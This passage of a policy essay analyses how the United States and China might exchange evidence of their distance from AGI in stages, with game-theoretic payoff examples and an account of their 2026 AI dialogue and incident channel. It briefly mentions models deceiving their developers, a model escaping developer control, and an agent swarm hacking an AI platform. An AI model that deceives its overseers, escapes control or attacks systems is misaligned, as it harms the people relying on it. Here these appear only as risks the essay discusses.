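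The two sides could also exchange different information. SALT II included such an arrangement. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement about the Soviet Backfire bomber and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of those commitments.

Washington might learn more from figures on Chinese computing power than from China's distance from AGI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, that source runs out as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Washington therefore could not tell from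 the gap alone how long it could safely pause. The model leaves out the security risks of openness, which for the leader include giving away ideas in the evidence it discloses.

Beijing could supply these figures and its exact distance, and Washington could compensate it instead of revealing its own distance. In the four-distance example, a state at 48 months loses 26.25 by going from general silence to exact proof, while a state at 3 months loses 118.25, so the laggard would need much less compensation than the leader. A trusted outsider could certify Beijing's report without passing on the evidence, though Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the outsider's impartiality or fear that its rival has infiltrated it.

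If the United States paid China to disclose its progress but disclosed nothing in return, China would get money but no warning of an American breakthrough. Whether China accepted would depend on how close to AGI it thought the United States was. If it believed that AGI was years away, it could take the money and ask for American disclosure again later. If it suspected that the United States was three months away, the one-sided offer would seem to confirm that suspicion.

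## Disclosure in stages

When two states exchange full reports of their distance from AGI all at once, each risks a great deal on the other's honesty. *Phased disclosure* divides the exchange into steps, and each state takes a step only if the other carried out the previous one. Washington and Beijing might begin by warning each other about accidents and discuss their distances only after several smaller exchanges. If one cheated early, the other would lose little.

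### Why small steps can work

The psychologist Charles Osgood, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), advised the United States to make small concessions to the Soviet Union without waiting for a deal. It should announce each one in advance, invite a reply, and go ahead on schedule even if none came. If Moscow responded, the next concession could be larger. Osgood required that no concession weaken America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so that a mistake about Soviet intentions would never be fatal.

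President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Talks on a treaty were already under way, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, so the announcement may have mattered less than the timing suggests. Moscow could also detect atmospheric tests from abroad and didn't have to take Kennedy's word, whereas Beijing has no such way to check a statement about American AI research.

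Small steps may also show whether a rival deserves trust. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguishes between states that would cooperate if they expected others to do the same and states that would exploit others' cooperation. A gesture reassures a rival only if a trustworthy state would be willing to make it and an exploitative one would find it too great a sacrifice. Kydd thinks Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s, including a unilateral cut of half a million troops, met this condition.

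By Kydd's standard, a very small first step proves little. Suppose two states exchange information in two steps, and the first step contains a share *a* of the total value. A state gets 1 for each unit of value if both sides report, and 1.5 if it takes the other's report and gives none. The exchange ends if either state cheats. A state that plans to cheat can wait for the second step and get a + 1.5(1 − a), or cheat at once and get 1.5a. Waiting is better unless *a* is above 0.75, so the first step would have to contain more than three quarters of the total value to expose the cheat. A smaller share would be enough if the cheat doubted that there would be a second step.

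A small first step limits the damage if trust is misplaced, but it does little to show whether it is. A better test is a step that would hurt a cheating state more than an honest one. For example, a government that lets outside evaluators look for unreleased models gives up some secrecy, but it loses far more if it has been lying about them.

Economists have studied why rivals share information even when they do not trust each other. In "Conversations among Competitors" (2008), Jeremy Stein considers two competitors who take turns telling each other ideas. Each can think of a useful improvement only after hearing the other's latest idea, so a competitor that keeps quiet cuts off its own supply. In a simplified version, telling an idea costs *l*, because it helps the rival. With probability *p* the rival replies with an improvement worth *v*. Talking is worthwhile if

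p × v > l.

With v = 10 and l = 4, the chance of a reply must exceed 40%. The conversation must also have no turn that both sides know is the last, because nobody would give away an idea on that turn. Stein finds that rough ideas can travel far through a network of competitors, while valuable ones stay within small groups.

Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz, in "Selling Information" (2016), explain how a seller can be paid for proof when no court will enforce the sale. A buyer who has seen the proof has no reason to pay for it, and a seller who is paid first may turn out to have no proof. They find that selling the proof in many small pieces, with a payment for each, can help.

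Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing is far behind and has no hidden programme. A pause in American development would be worth 100 to Washington if so and −100 if not. If Beijing sells its whole proof at once, Washington will pay up to 50 in advance, which Beijing keeps whether or not the proof holds up. If Beijing splits the proof into two equally valuable tests, Washington will pay about 29 for each. An honest Beijing passes both and gets 59, while a dishonest one may fail the first test and never receive the second payment, so it can expect only 41. With very many tests, the honest state's total rises to 69. The sale requires that Beijing can divide its evidence into checkable pieces and that it loses nothing by revealing the truth except the chance to charge for it.

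Stein's model applies to safety research, because one laboratory can improve another's method. It does not apply to reports of a state's distance from AGI, because learning that Beijing is nine months away does not help Washington discover anything new to share in return. A laggard might sell proof of its distance in pieces if the payment made up for its lost leverage, but a leader near the AGI threshold could not do so safely, because the last piece might provoke an attack.

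### A possible sequence

The illustrative sequence below starts with the least revealing exchanges. The band is the coarse report discussed earlier, "more than six months away".

| Step | What the leader reveals | What the laggard reveals | What it costs to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | An accident, and some of what its models can do | The same, and weak points in its controls | Little: a state can simply fail to report |
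| Testing methods | Which dangers it looks for, and how | The same, and gaps in its testing | Little: each side keeps what it has learned |
| Safety research | Ways to control and monitor advanced models | Which problems its own researchers have reached | Little for the laggard, which keeps the leader's methods |
| Bands | Whether it is within six months of AGI | Whether it has a hidden programme that close | A lot: a missing report looks like a short distance |
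| Exact distance | How soon it will reach AGI | How far behind it is | Little beforehand, but nobody can take the report back |

Even an incident alert can reveal progress. In July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Lim and Kok (2026) recount in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If the United States had told China about the attack before it became public, China would have learned that an American company could run such a swarm and roughly what the swarm could do. Ding found the same difficulty in safety warnings between laboratories.

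Testing methods reveal less, and CAISI already publishes much of its method for comparing models. But governments would have to keep the test questions secret, because a rival could train its models to answer them.

In the third step, governments could share alignment methods, which are ways of making AI systems do what people intend, while keeping private the methods that make the systems more capable. The leader has a selfish reason to agree, since an accident in China could harm Americans. If Chinese companies had better ways to detect when a model is deceiving its developers, they could reduce that danger without getting closer to AGI.

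In practice the two kinds of method overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models follow human wishes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A laggard given that method in 2021 would have gained a much more useful product as well as a safer one.

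Safety research can also reveal information about the models behind it. If an American laboratory described how it supervises agents that work unaided for a month, Beijing could infer that such agents exist. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests verification methods and shared protocols as safer subjects. Better verification would also make the later steps easier, so governments have good reason to begin with it.

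### Who leaves first

Suppose the leader is more than six months from AGI, so it can truthfully make the band report. The figures below are invented and show each side's gain or loss from each step.

| Step | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | +2 | +2 |
| Testing methods | +2 | +2 |
| Safety research | −3 | +6 |
| Bands | +8 | −4 |
| Exact distance | −20 | +10 |

The leader will refuse to give its exact distance, because it would lose 20 by doing so and no later stage would make up for the loss. The laggard can foresee this. It would have accepted a loss of 4 from the band report to get the 10 it expected in the next stage, but without that 10 it refuses to report its band too. The leader would have accepted a loss of 3 from sharing safety research only to see the laggard's band, so it now keeps its research to itself. The two sides still share incident alerts and testing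 methods, but nothing else, because both gain from each of these whatever happens later.

Both states would do better than this if they went as far as reporting bands and then stopped. The leader would get 9 instead of 4, and the laggard 6 instead of 4. But once the laggard has the safety research, it has gained 10, and reporting its band would reduce that to 6.

One remedy is to combine the two steps. If each side must disclose its band and share its safety research together, the leader gains 5 and the laggard gains 2, so both accept. But the combined step is larger, and a laggard that sent a false report would still get the leader's research. Combining the steps works only if the leader can check the laggard's report before handing anything over.

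No combination makes disclosing the exact distance worthwhile. Disclosure lowers the leader's payoff by 20 and raises the laggard's by 10, so even if the laggard handed over its entire gain, the leader would still lose 10. These figures would change if the leader had strong defences, or if restraint pledges made the laggard less afraid of what the leader would do with AGI. Otherwise the two states should leave exact distance out of the plan and keep repeating the band reports with no fixed end.

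Repeated bands still have a last report, and the first missing one gives the leader away. The states could agree that each may skip some reports without explanation. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader has come within six months, and a leader further away would skip one report in four at random. When a report is missing, the laggard should put the chance at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 31%.

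That is below both of the strike thresholds used earlier, 0.4 and 0.6. But a leader that is close has to skip the next report as well, and after two missing reports the chance rises to 64%, above both thresholds. The arrangement therefore protects the leader for one missed report. If reports came every six months, the leader could reach AGI in that time without the laggard receiving any useful warning, so Beijing would have little reason to sign the agreement.

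### When the threshold is near

States keep to an exchange partly because they want it to continue, so the exchange weakens as the time left shrinks. The leader may no longer need it after reaching AGI. Suppose each month of exchange before then is worth 2 units to the leader, and it could gain 12 by quitting to hide a breakthrough. The leader does better by staying while more than six months remain. It would lose 72 units by leaving 36 months before AGI, but only 6 by leaving three months before.

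If both sides knew when the leader would leave, the laggard would have a reason to leave just before then, and the leader just before that. Not knowing the date helps prevent this. If the leader has a one-in-36 chance of reaching the threshold each month, the exchange has 36 months left on average, however long it has already lasted. This gives the states another reason not to exchange exact distances, since both could work out from an accurate report when cooperation would end.

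One remedy is to start early, because states 36 and 42 months from AGI would both have years of exchange to lose. Habits formed then might last a little longer than calculated, because officials who have dealt with each other for two years know whom to call and what a normal report looks like. But a leader that sees a decisive advantage three months away is unlikely to give it up to preserve a habit. Governments may also not start until AGI is close, because they have the least reason to hurry when it seems far off.

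### Reports that go out of date

METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so during a six-month stage it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the best models can do 27-hour tasks when the stage begins, they can do 86-hour tasks when it ends. A rival that waited for the next report would rely for much of the stage on a description of far weaker models.

Even accurate reports of distance also go out of date. A state seven months from AGI can truthfully report that it is more than six months away. If reports come every six months, its rival hears nothing more until the state is one month away. If the state's research doubled in speed just after the report, it would reach AGI in three and a half months, before the next report was due.

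If the stages are slow, the leader can also reach AGI before they are complete. Five stages of six months each take two and a half years. A leader that began 36 months from AGI would have six months left after the last stage, but one that began 12 months away would reach AGI just as the two sides turned to safety research.

Monthly reports would help, since the time horizon grows by only about a fifth in a month. But for inspectors to check a report every month, a government would have to give them almost permanent access, which would put its secrets at risk. A series of reports would also reveal how fast a programme was moving, which a state might want to hide more than its position.

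The two states could instead agree to report whenever something important happened, such as AI systems taking over most of a company's research. The rival would not have to wait for the next scheduled report. But the report would alarm the rival just when the leader most feared an attack, and the leader would have a strong motive to interpret the rule narrowly.

Running several steps at once would save more time. If both states were far from the threshold, they could start sharing incident alerts, testing methods and bands in the same month. They would lose the chance to test each other on small matters first, but such tests would not have exposed a determined cheat.

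### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China came closest to a real first step in 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opened with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the idea of a dialogue in May but did not formalise it.

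In July, former American officials argued that the talks were worth holding because discussing safety would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They may be right, but Chinese officials can read the same argument, and a lagging state that wants to hide its weaknesses would take it as a reason to say little.

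On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI and placed them under the existing mechanism for trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That gave the dialogue experienced negotiators and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could now interrupt it.

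Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

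The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The commitments rest on each government's own statement.

Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

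Trust is hard to build if nobody has defined a reportable incident, because a government that stays silent breaks no promise and its rival learns nothing about its reliability. A rule such as "report within two days if a model escapes its developer's control" would give each side a promise to keep or break, although each would still have to detect incidents the other didn't report.

Some people close to the Chinese government seem to want firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for November. Under this agenda, China and the United States should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese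 negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues in November.

American officials were more cautious about rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

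Analysts disagreed about how much the channel would achieve. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires the two sides only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He thought named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures could prevent a miscalculation early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the channel was achievable but wondered whether the governments would use it well, and expected companies to compete as hard as before.

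Past experience supports Harjani's doubt. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. AI incidents pose a further problem because companies would usually learn of them first. Lim and Kok note that the proposed system did not involve companies, so a government might have nothing to report until a company chose to tell it.

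Before the November meeting, Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a second step. Testing methods come right after incident alerts in the illustrative sequence, so the two governments seemed to be moving in roughly that order.

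Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. It does not mention the incident channel.

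Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise covers how each country uses AI in war, but not how advanced that AI is. Neither side described any way to check that the promise is kept.

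These accounts also did not report an exchange of testing methods or a threshold for alerts. They describe a conversation between the leaders, and it is unclear whether the officials' dialogue promised for November took place. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri wrote in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next session was still set for November. He called the incident channel a good first step but observed that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

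Neither government promised in its 2026 commitments to report how far its companies are from AGI, even in bands, or to let the other check. An alert might accidentally reveal a little about an advanced model, but a state could keep every commitment announced so far and still reach AGI without warning its rival.

The United States also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Osgood thought a state could make conciliatory gestures while remaining firm elsewhere, and Washington had kept chips out of the alert proposal from the start. Beijing may still give more weight to the chip controls than to the dialogue, because the controls affect how soon China can reach AGI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least agree on what counts as an incident. Such an agreement would not reveal how far either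 side is from AGI, and it would let each side see the other keep a first promise.
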